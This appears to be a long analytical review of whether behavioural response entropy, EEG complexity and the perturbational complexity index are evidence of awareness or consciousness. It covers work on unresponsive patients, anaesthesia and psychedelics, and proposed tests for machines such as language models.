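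A patient with locked-in syndrome is awake and aware but almost completely paralysed, often able to move only the eyes. An observer who counts hand movements would calculate an entropy of zero, while one who counts upward and downward glances might get close to one bit per question if the patient answers yes about as often as no. In the most severe cases, the patient cannot move the eyes either. In *Beyond computational equivalence*, Palminteri and Wu (2026) accept that brain recordings can be sufficient evidence of consciousness in such cases.

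A low entropy score counts against awareness only if the system can make the responses on the observer's list and the observer can detect them. Whether an observer records a response can depend on how closely they look. *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* (2025) describes deliberate movements that a camera and software can find in patients who seem unresponsive.

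### When a score counts as evidence

A defender of the measure could give up premise 2 and claim only that a high score makes awareness more likely. Whether it does depends on how often aware and unaware systems reach such a score:

odds of awareness after the score = odds before × P(score, if aware) / P(score, if unaware)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If aware and unaware systems reach the score equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. This can happen even if every aware system scores highly, because every unaware system might too.

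The table uses invented percentages to show the effect. It starts from a one-in-six probability of awareness because *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (Shiller, Duffy and colleagues, 2026) starts every system at a one-in-six probability of consciousness.

| Aware systems with a high score | Unaware systems with a high score | Likelihood ratio | Probability of awareness after a high score |
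|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 17% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 23% |
| 60% | 20% | 3 | 38% |
| 20% | 60% | 0.33 | 6% |

The ratio depends on which unaware systems the observer considers. Any entropy above zero strongly favours a rat over a stone, but a U-value of almost exactly 1 favours a die over a rat. Anyone who treats entropy as evidence of awareness therefore has to say what the alternatives are.

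High response entropy is some evidence of functional awareness if the observer can rule out the usual ways that unaware systems produce it. Suppose an engineer knows that a robot has no source of randomness, no stored routine and no memory of earlier signals. Any variation in its responses must then come from the current signals, so its response entropy equals the mutual information between its responses and those signals. This rules out random number generation as the source of the entropy, but doesn't distinguish the robot from a vending machine, whose responses also depend on its inputs.

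In animals, the timing of changes in entropy can help distinguish flexible behaviour from random choice. An animal that chooses at random has the same entropy throughout a reversal test. If entropy is low while the food stays in one place, rises when the food moves and falls again as the animal finds the new place, a fixed amount of noise would rarely produce the same pattern. The evidence is this pattern together with the animal's success, whatever the average entropy for the session.

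None of this makes the score direct evidence of felt awareness. It can be evidence of felt awareness only to the extent that functional awareness is, which depends on the disputed premise 4. Someone who thinks the two kinds of awareness are unrelated would not consider felt awareness any more likely, even given conclusive evidence of functional awareness.

### Raising the score with noise

The likelihood ratio can also change once people select systems for a high score. Suppose a machine always presses the correct one of four buttons, but signal 1 arrives 70% of the time and each of the other three 10%. Its U-value is only 0.68 because it has to press button 1 most of the time. A developer then makes many slightly different copies of the machine, keeps those with the highest U-values and repeats the process.

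Any copy with higher response entropy than the original must make mistakes, because correct presses would be exactly as uneven as the signals. The easiest way to make such a copy is to have it ignore the signal on some trials and pick a button at random.

| Presses chosen at random | U-value | Mutual information (bits) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 1.36 | 100% |
| 20% | 0.79 | 0.74 | 85% |
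| 50% | 0.92 | 0.28 | 63% |
| All | 1 | 0 | 25% |

The developer would end up with a random number generator, even if the process began with a machine that always pressed button 1. Learning to use the signals would raise that machine's U-value from 0 to 0.68, but adding enough noise would raise it to 1. In a language model, raising the temperature has much the same effect as adding noise, so an experimenter may not need to train anything.

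This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Palminteri and Wu discuss it in connection with language models, whose training leads them to display traits that people associate with consciousness. High entropy is much easier to produce than conversation because it requires only a source of random numbers, so a score that someone has deliberately increased is almost no evidence of awareness.

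### Profiles of awareness

If a system can easily reach a single score without awareness, one alternative is to test what it can do with information. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose a way to do this for artificial systems. They define awareness as the abilities to process, store and use information for goal-directed action, which is close to functional awareness. They leave open whether such systems feel anything.

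Their proposal has five provisional dimensions:

- spatial awareness, such as finding a route or tracking an object;
- temporal awareness, such as anticipating an event;
- self-awareness, in the minimal sense of monitoring one's own physical state, such as detecting a fault;
- metacognitive awareness, such as judging how confident to be or when to seek more information;
- agentive awareness, such as recognising which actions are possible and coordinating them with others.

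An evaluator chooses abilities within each dimension and tests each one with several tasks suited to the system. The resulting profile can be high on one dimension and low on another. Meertens and colleagues note that research on disorders of consciousness has been moving away from a single scale for similar reasons. A profile would suit an unresponsive patient, who might show no ability to act on the world but still hold an instruction in mind for half a minute.

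A system has an ability only if it succeeds reliably and not by coincidence. A system that picks one of four buttons at random gets a single trial right a quarter of the time, but gets ten in a row right only about once in a million attempts. Repeating the test therefore makes success by luck very unlikely. A system could still pass by memorising the answers, so the evaluator also has to vary the conditions. For example, a robot that can find its way should still do so when the lighting, obstacles and route change.

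Meertens and colleagues suggest judging each ability by its reliability across trials, its robustness when something disrupts the system, and its flexibility, by which they mean generalisation to new conditions. Flexibility in this sense has little to do with spreading responses evenly, since a system may generalise perfectly by giving the same correct response in a hundred new settings. Reliability would normally mean lower entropy within each situation.

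Their criteria exclude thermostats, which respond to temperature but cannot adapt their response or combine temperature with other information. A looser definition of functional awareness might include them.

More information does not always improve performance. Meertens and colleagues describe an experiment by Lee and colleagues with a swarm of robots in a warehouse-style transport task. The researchers varied whether the robots knew each box's quadrant or its exact location, and whether they knew only that they had a fault or also what it was. The robots with the most information of both kinds were not the most efficient. This is the reason for the phrase "just aware enough", and it also means that an evaluator can't infer a system's level of awareness directly from its performance.

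The framework is still an outline. Meertens and colleagues deliberately leave the specific tasks and metrics to others, and their profiles of three systems are hypothetical. The robot experiment tested how awareness affected the robots' work, on the assumption that they were aware, so it did not test whether the method can detect awareness.

### Can behaviour show consciousness?

Meertens and colleagues judge awareness mainly by behaviour, but they are not trying to detect experience. There is a wider dispute about whether behaviour can be evidence of experience.

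Palminteri and Wu think researchers should attribute consciousness to a system when doing so helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They are responding to those who would look inside the system for the computations that, according to some theory, produce consciousness. Palminteri and Wu accept that finding these could be sufficient, but object to requiring it. Researchers disagree on which computations matter, and brains and large language models are both too complex for anyone to read their computations directly. The theories themselves also began with behaviour, because researchers had to agree on which human behaviour indicated consciousness before they could look for its mechanism.

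Palminteri and Wu use the same kind of probabilistic reasoning as above. People have a very high prior probability of consciousness, so a little behavioural evidence is enough to conclude that someone is conscious. The prior is lower for an octopus and lower still for a language model, which is physically very unlike any system known to be conscious. Palminteri and Wu put the prior for other people at effectively 1. This can't apply to a patient who may be in a coma, because no evidence could change a probability of 1 and there would be no reason to run a test.

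Vorobeva, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Behavioral Evidence is Still Insufficient to Identify Consciousness*, argue against an earlier version of this position. Their main example is an enormous table that lists a suitable response to every possible input. A machine that looked up its responses in the table would behave like a conscious being, but few people would think it was one. Researchers can infer mental states from human behaviour because they already know enough about people to rule out such a table. They cannot rule it out for a computer program, which might produce the same behaviour in many different ways.

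Vorobeva and colleagues want researchers to state which internal processes make up consciousness, look for them by measuring what happens between input and response, and revise the theory when it fails. They also cite a proof by van Rooij and colleagues that, without strong assumptions about a system, the number of observations needed to confirm how it behaves grows exponentially with the complexity of the behaviour.

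Palminteri and Wu reply to the table example that no physical machine could store every possible conversation or search the table quickly enough to keep up. This rules out a literal table, but the objection requires only that some unconscious process produce the behaviour. Palminteri and Wu seem to provide an example themselves, because they think current language models, which converse fluently, are very likely not conscious. They can respond that fluent conversation has become weaker evidence of consciousness now that unconscious systems may produce it. But then the value of any behaviour as evidence depends on what else can produce it, which is much of what Vorobeva and colleagues argue.

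Vorobeva and colleagues are less convincing when they say that Bayesian reasoning cannot turn insufficient evidence into sufficient evidence. Palminteri and Wu are not looking for proof, and evidence that raises a probability from 10% to 40% is useful without being conclusive.

The findings in unresponsive patients can support both sides. Brain tests detected what bedside behaviour had not shown, as Vorobeva and colleagues would expect. But the centres in Bodien and colleagues' study first checked their methods on healthy volunteers, 70% to 100% of whom tested positive. The researchers knew what the brain activity meant because people who could move and speak had produced it on request, which supports Palminteri and Wu's claim that interpreting brain markers depends on behaviour.

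The two sides should agree that high response entropy alone does not justify inferring consciousness. Palminteri and Wu would infer consciousness only if it explained the behaviour better than the alternatives, and a source of random numbers is a much simpler explanation of a high U-value. Their reply about impossible machines does not help, because rolling an ordinary die can produce a high U-value.

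### Combining several kinds of evidence

Because each kind of evidence can mislead, Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *Triangulating Evidence for Machine Consciousness Claims*, propose combining four kinds for AI systems: behaviour, internal mechanisms, the effects of deliberate changes, and ratings by human observers. The ratings are used to estimate how far a system's writing style makes it seem conscious. Without them, the method gives no probability of consciousness.

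Researchers tried part of the method on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro in February 2026. Its answers to questions about itself scored 0.80 out of 1 after a penalty for inconsistent answers to different wordings of the same question. Asking it to play a fully conscious entity barely changed the score. But it failed all four tests in which the researchers changed the conditions, for example by raising the temperature or instructing it to contradict its earlier description of itself. They had predicted that raising the temperature would make the answers more varied without much affecting the score, but this prediction failed.

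This was a small trial with three questions, and the model judged its own answers. It still illustrates why a second kind of evidence is useful, since the behavioural score alone looked quite good. Hughes and Nguyen did not calculate a probability because they had no access to the model's internal workings and collected no observer ratings.

### One weak indicator among several

Response entropy is most defensible as a small part of an assessment of this kind. It is easy to calculate for a crab, a child or a chatbot, and doing so doesn't require choosing a theory of consciousness. It also sets an upper limit on how much a system's recorded responses can depend on its situation. A system that could respond in many ways but always does the same thing shows no behavioural sign of functional awareness.

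Shiller and colleagues' model combines 206 indicators under 13 views of consciousness. One indicator, similar to response entropy, is the variability of a system's responses to the same or similar stimuli. The U-value cannot exclude a coin, but this indicator should, because experts judge whether the variation is "meaningful". Other indicators include consistent preferences and a stable personality, which would tend to make behaviour less varied.

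The indicators affect the result through broader features, such as flexibility. One of the 13 views is based on similarity to human information processing. On this view, the model's settings imply that 90% of conscious systems are flexible, as are 75% of unconscious ones. Finding flexibility therefore multiplies the odds of consciousness by only 1.2, raising a starting probability of one in six to 19%. Finding no flexibility multiplies the odds by 0.4, lowering the probability to 7%. These figures are the researchers' assumptions, and they concern flexibility itself. Variability is only indirect evidence of flexibility, so its effect should be smaller.

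If the settings are roughly right, the absence of flexibility is more informative than its presence. A very low entropy score might therefore be more informative than a high one, provided that the task called for varied responses and the system could make them. The unresponsive patients could not make varied responses, so this would not apply to them.

Several weak indicators can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are reasonably independent. Five independent indicators, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would multiply the odds by about 7.6, raising a probability of one in six to 60%. The U-value, the entropy rate and Lempel-Ziv complexity would not count as three independent indicators, because a single source of noise can raise all of them at once.

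## Why entropy-like measures of brain activity fare better

Entropy has a better record as a sign of consciousness when researchers measure it in brain activity rather than in behaviour. This work assumes that conscious experience is varied, because each moment differs from the others, and unified, because a person experiences each moment as a whole. A conscious brain should therefore produce many different patterns of activity, and its parts should influence one another.

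### Brain activity under propofol

*Complexity of Multi-Dimensional Spontaneous EEG Decreases during Propofol Induced General Anaesthesia* (Schartner, Seth and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed EEG recordings of seven healthy people before, during and after anaesthesia. It counted them as unconscious once they stopped responding to commands.

The researchers chose 25 electrodes spread over the scalp and cut the recordings into ten-second segments, with 250 readings a second. For each reading, they gave an electrode a 1 if its signal was stronger than its own average and a 0 otherwise. They then joined the 25 digits from each reading in time order, making a string of 62,500 digits per segment. They calculated the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity, the number of distinct patterns it contains, and divided it by the complexity of the same digits in random order. A score of 1 means the activity is as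 varied as noise.

All seven people scored lower under anaesthesia than when awake, and the difference was large in six of them (more than 0.8 standard deviations). A single threshold separated all seven waking averages from the anaesthetised ones, although the researchers chose it after seeing the data. The average score under mild sedation fell in between.

Schartner and colleagues also calculated an ordinary Shannon entropy. They treated each reading's pattern of 25 digits as one response and measured how evenly the brain spread its activity over the possible patterns. This is the same calculation as H(R), and it separated the two states just as well, so the formula is not what makes the U-value such poor evidence of awareness. (There are about 34 million possible patterns and only 2,500 readings in a segment, so the entropy could not exceed 11.3 of the possible 25 bits. Dividing by the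 score of a shuffled segment of the same length allowed for this.)

Noise still scores highest on these measures. In a simulation, 25 unrelated random sequences scored 1, and the score fell towards 0 as the researchers replaced them with copies of a single sequence. The measures capture variety but cannot show whether the parts interact, because 25 random number generators in separate rooms would also score 1. Schartner and colleagues argue that variety in a brain probably requires some interaction, since most regions of the cortex receive strong input from the same deeper structures.

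The measures work here largely because the experiment compares a waking brain only with the same brain under propofol, when slow waves dominate its activity. They would not distinguish a waking brain's activity from random noise, such as radio static.

A simpler measure, the share of the signal's power in slow waves, separated waking from anaesthesia equally well, but unlike Lempel-Ziv complexity, it was poor at distinguishing waking from mild sedation. The fall in complexity remained when the researchers compared each recording with an artificial one that had the same mix of frequencies, so it was not just a by-product of the slow waves. But if two different measures can both detect anaesthesia, this success does not show that consciousness depends on what either one measures.

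Diversity can also rise above its normal waking level. Orłowski and Bola (2023), in *Sensory modality defines the relation between EEG Lempel–Ziv diversity and meaningfulness*, review studies in which LSD, psilocybin and ketamine raised diversity, and raised it more in people who reported more intense experiences. This is better evidence of a link with experience because these people were conscious throughout, although the drugs also change many other things about the brain.

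### The perturbational complexity index

Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) developed a measure that tests for variety and interaction together. Instead of recording whatever the brain happens to be doing, researchers disturb it and measure the complexity of its response. The calculation of this perturbational complexity index has five steps:

1. A coil held against the head delivers a brief magnetic pulse that activates the nerve cells beneath it. The researchers repeat the pulse many times.
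2. EEG electrodes record the response. In *Evaluating the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation on Disorders of Consciousness*, for example, 62 electrodes recorded the 300 milliseconds after each pulse. A computer model estimates which parts of the cortex produced the signals.
3. A statistical test compares the activity at each place and moment with the activity before the pulse. The result is a grid with a 1 wherever the pulse made a significant difference and a 0 everywhere else.
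4. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm counts the distinct patterns in the grid.
5. The researchers divide this count by the number of patterns expected in a random grid of the same size with the same share of 1s.

As a formula, the index is:

PCI = c × log₂ L / (L × H)

Here c is the number of patterns, L is the number of entries in the grid, and H is the entropy of a single entry, calculated from the share of 1s. Suppose a grid of 10,000 entries contains 150 patterns. If half the entries are 1s, H is 1 bit and a random grid would have about 750 patterns, so the index is 0.20. If only a tenth are 1s, H is 0.47 bits and a random grid would have about 350 patterns, so the index is 0.42. The last step therefore corrects for how much of the brain responded.

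A response scores high only if it reaches many areas and affects them differently, so one that stays near the coil scores low, as does one that spreads widely but looks the same everywhere. According to Schartner and colleagues, the response in unconscious people stays local and looks much the same at every electrode, while in conscious people it spreads across the cortex and differs from place to place.

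The pulse protects the index from noise. Activity unrelated to the pulse is as likely to be high as low at any moment after it, so it tends to cancel out when many repetitions are averaged. Averaging 100 repetitions, for example, reduces it to about a tenth, and the statistical test removes most of what remains. A brain region that behaved like a random number generator would therefore add almost nothing to the index, but it would raise the score on a measure of ongoing activity. The experiment on the fly's neuron repeated the same motion for this reason.

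Another advantage, noted in the 2026 expert review *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, is that the pulse acts on the cortex directly, so patients do not have to see, hear, move or follow instructions. The index can therefore be high in aware but unresponsive patients, whose awareness a behavioural measure would miss.

### Checking the index against people's reports

A test of consciousness is hard to check on people who cannot say whether they are conscious. In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) first validated the index on 150 people who could, including healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients able to communicate. They then applied it to patients who could not report their state.

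These reports matter because responsiveness and consciousness do not always occur together. Orłowski and Bola note that the index stays high during rapid eye movement sleep and ketamine anaesthesia, when people do not respond but can have vivid dreams or hallucinations. It falls in deeper sleep and under several other anaesthetics. A measure of responsiveness alone would not show this difference. The reports are imperfect, though, because someone who dreamed and then forgot the dream would be wrongly classed as having been unconscious.

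The index also detects most patients in a minimally conscious state, who show limited or inconsistent signs of awareness. *Revolutionizing treatment for disorders of consciousness* reports that it identified 94% of the minimally conscious patients in a group of 38. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* describes an independent test in which 11 of 12 such patients scored above the threshold from the earlier research.

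In the same test, four of the 11 patients who seemed awake but unaware also scored above it. They may have been covertly conscious, as some unresponsive patients are, or the index may have misclassified them. The patients couldn't report whether they were conscious, so the test provides good evidence that the index rarely misses consciousness but much weaker evidence that it rarely gives false alarms.

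### Films, speech and static

If diversity reflects experience, it should also vary with what a conscious person is experiencing. Boly, Sasai and colleagues tested this in *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* (2015). They used functional MRI to scan six people watching a silent four-minute clip from Charlie Chaplin's *City Lights*, the same clip with its four-second segments in random order, and a version with the pixels of every frame shuffled, which looked like television static.

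As images, the static was the most complex of the three, because every frame was different and none could be predicted from the others. But it looks the same throughout to a viewer, so the researchers expected it to produce the least varied brain activity.

Each person saw each version 30 times, and the researchers counted only activity that occurred consistently at the same point in the clip. In one analysis they compared the brain's activity with its activity during a black screen, and in another with its average during the clip. The table gives the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the images and of the brain activity. The brain scores are averages, scaled so that each person's highest score is 1.

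| Clip | Images | Brain, compared with black screen | Brain, compared with clip average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original film | 1,356 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Scrambled film | 1,773 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Static | 2,976 | 0.59 | 0.05 |

The brain scores ranked the clips in the opposite order to the image scores, so the complexity of the brain activity did not simply reflect the complexity of the images. The static produced the least complex activity in all six people in both analyses. The original film produced the most complex activity in five of the six people in the first analysis and in all six in the second.

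The result for static partly reflects how much of the brain responded. Static activated far fewer places than the film did, and the researchers deliberately did not correct for the share of 1s, although the perturbational index does. This is less of a problem when comparing the two versions of the film, which activated similar amounts of the brain overall.

Boly and colleagues preferred Lempel-Ziv complexity to plain entropy because a repetitive signal can still have high entropy. If a clip kept alternating between one picture and a black screen, the brain's activity would have high entropy but be easy to compress, like the cycling machine's presses.

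The relation did not hold for speech. In Bola, Orłowski and colleagues (2018), *Informativeness of Auditory Stimuli Does Not Affect EEG Signal Diversity*, 19 people listened to an audiobook at five speeds, from 65% to 135% of normal. The researchers expected faster speech to produce more varied experience and so more diverse brain activity, but speed made no detectable difference. For diversity across all electrodes together, the results were about seven times as likely if speed had no effect as if it had one. For diversity at single electrodes, they were about four times as likely. Playing the speech backwards, which made it unintelligible, made no detectable difference either.

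Diversity was higher when the participants sat in silence than when they listened to normal speech. Bola and colleagues suggest that the participants' minds may have wandered between thoughts, sounds and bodily sensations during the silence, making their experience more varied. The researchers did not ask the participants what they had experienced, so this explanation is untested. Diversity across all the electrodes also fell over the session in every participant, perhaps because they became less alert. An experimenter who always presented the conditions in the same order could mistake this decline for an effect of the material.

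Orłowski and Bola then compared vision and hearing in one experiment. They showed 24 people *Tom and Jerry* cartoons and played them an audiobook, each in original, scrambled and noise versions. At single electrodes, the original cartoon produced more diverse activity than visual noise, but the original speech produced less diverse activity than auditory noise. Both differences were modest, a little under 0.3 standard deviations. When the researchers analysed all the electrodes together, the effect of meaning did not differ significantly between the senses.

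This may be because brain rhythms follow the rhythm of speech, so intelligible speech makes activity more synchronised and less varied. Whatever the cause, the finding counts against using the diversity of ongoing brain activity as a general index of how varied someone's experience is. Diversity could still distinguish waking from anaesthesia, where the differences are much larger.

The finding does not count against the perturbational index, which neither speech experiment used. Participants heard each passage only once, so the researchers could not separate activity that followed the speech from everything else the brain was doing. Boly and colleagues could, because they had 30 showings. Orłowski and Bola mention two further limits of their method. Reducing each signal to 1s and 0s discards much of the information in it, and what remains may mostly reflect slow changes in the signal's strength.

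### What a response distribution leaves out

The perturbational index and the U-value both measure variety, but researchers calculate the index only from activity that consistently follows a pulse whose timing they know. A response distribution has no equivalent step to filter out random presses, so they all count in full. The closest equivalent in behaviour is a serial reversal test analysed phase by phase.

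The index also uses activity from many parts of the brain at once. A rat choosing between four levers makes one press at a time, and a list of its presses cannot show whether they came from many interacting parts or a single source of noise. The index is high only if the pulse's effect spreads from one part of the brain to others and differs between them.

Calibration is the hardest of these features to reproduce in behaviour. Someone in dreamless sleep, someone dreaming and someone hallucinating under ketamine may all lie still. Their response distributions would then be identical, so no threshold for the U-value could separate the dreamer and the ketamine user from the dreamless sleeper, however many reports the researchers collected afterwards.

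The calibration applies only to human brains, however. A score that separates waking from sleeping people may mean something quite different in a machine or in an octopus, whose nervous system has a different structure, and there are no reports from either to check it against.

### A perturbational test for machines

In *Beyond mimicry*, Niazi (2026) proposes a version of the index for digital computers, brain-like chips and laboratory-grown brain tissue, as part of the Machine Perturbational Complexity & Agency Battery. In a language model, the evaluator might flip individual bits or randomly alter the numbers that determine which parts of a text the model attends to. The evaluator would then calculate the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the resulting internal activity.

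The other parts of the battery test whether information spreads throughout the system, whether the system keeps to its stated values when breaking them would bring a reward, and whether it can repair a plan that has gone wrong.

Although the paper's abstract says that pilot studies demonstrate the battery's feasibility, the section on these studies contains only procedures, success criteria and expected outcomes, with no measurements from any system. The discussion of limitations also expands the battery's abbreviation differently and lists measures, such as the reduction of prediction errors, that are not among its four parts. The battery is therefore a proposal, and so far it provides no evidence about whether any machine is conscious.

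A pulse would also give less protection against misleading scores in a computer than it does in a brain. A cryptographic hash function, for example, is a short program that turns any file into a string of digits that looks random. Flipping one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the result, in a pattern that is practically impossible to compress. If an evaluator restarted the program from the same file each time, the change would also be perfectly repeatable. The program could then get a high score, although few people would think it was conscious.

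If the evaluator averaged the results over many different files, the effect of the flipped bit would cancel out and the score would be low. The result therefore depends on a choice that the proposal doesn't specify. Niazi also requires complexity to rise with the demands of a task and to predict how well the system handles new problems. This might exclude the hash function, but it tests competence, which is not the same as consciousness.

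### Emotional prompts and a processor's power limits

In *Discovering Machine Correlates of Consciousness*, Salvi and Wolfson (2026) collected data from machines to look for a hardware signal that a language model does not control but that changes when the model processes emotional text. They compare such signals to the brain and body signals that change with a person's emotions.

They measured power throttling, which happens when a processor slows down to stay within its heat and power limits. They recorded it every millisecond while two models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (70 billion), processed 20 emotional and 20 neutral prompts. A typical emotional prompt described an industrial accident, and a typical neutral one described filing a tax return. Each model completed 320 trials, eight for each prompt.

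For each trial, the researchers calculated five features of the throttling, including its Lempel-Ziv complexity and an entropy based on its frequencies. A program sorted the trials into two groups without labels showing which were emotional. For the larger model, the groupings from four of the features matched the true labels in 59% to 61% of trials, and complexity and entropy were both higher for emotional prompts. For the smaller model, no feature showed a significant difference.

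The effect is smaller than these percentages suggest. Salvi and Wolfson give the chance level as 50%, but they labelled the groups in whichever way matched best, which can only raise the match. When they randomly labelled trials of a single type, the average match was 53%. Their statistical tests also make the result look more certain than it is, because they treat the 160 trials of each type as independent, although these came from only 20 prompts.

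Salvi and Wolfson acknowledge that the emotional prompts also had a more varied vocabulary and a different style, either of which might affect the processor. They matched the two sets of prompts for length in Llama 2 tokens. Llama 3.1, the only model that showed an effect, divides text into tokens differently, so the sets may not have been equally long for it.

In a second experiment, the larger model processed all 20 prompts of one type without restarting between them. Throttling was about 5% higher for the emotional prompts, but complexity did not differ significantly, so the finding about complexity did not hold with this method.

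Salvi and Wolfson suggest a good test of their explanation, which is to ask the model to copy each emotional passage word for word. This would keep the passage the same but make the task mechanical. If the throttling did not change, the wording alone could explain the effect. They have not yet run this test.

The experiment has none of the features that make the perturbational index convincing. Salvi and Wolfson did not disturb the model's internal activity to trace how the effect spread. They measured a single total for the whole processor, which cannot show how the parts of the model interact. They also had no conscious and unconscious machines to calibrate the signal on. They say that their results do not show that Llama is conscious, but they also propose treating such signals as correlates of machine consciousness in the same sense as the neural signals in people. Scientists call those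 neural signals correlates of consciousness because people could report what they had experienced. So far, Salvi and Wolfson have correlated throttling only with the type of prompt.
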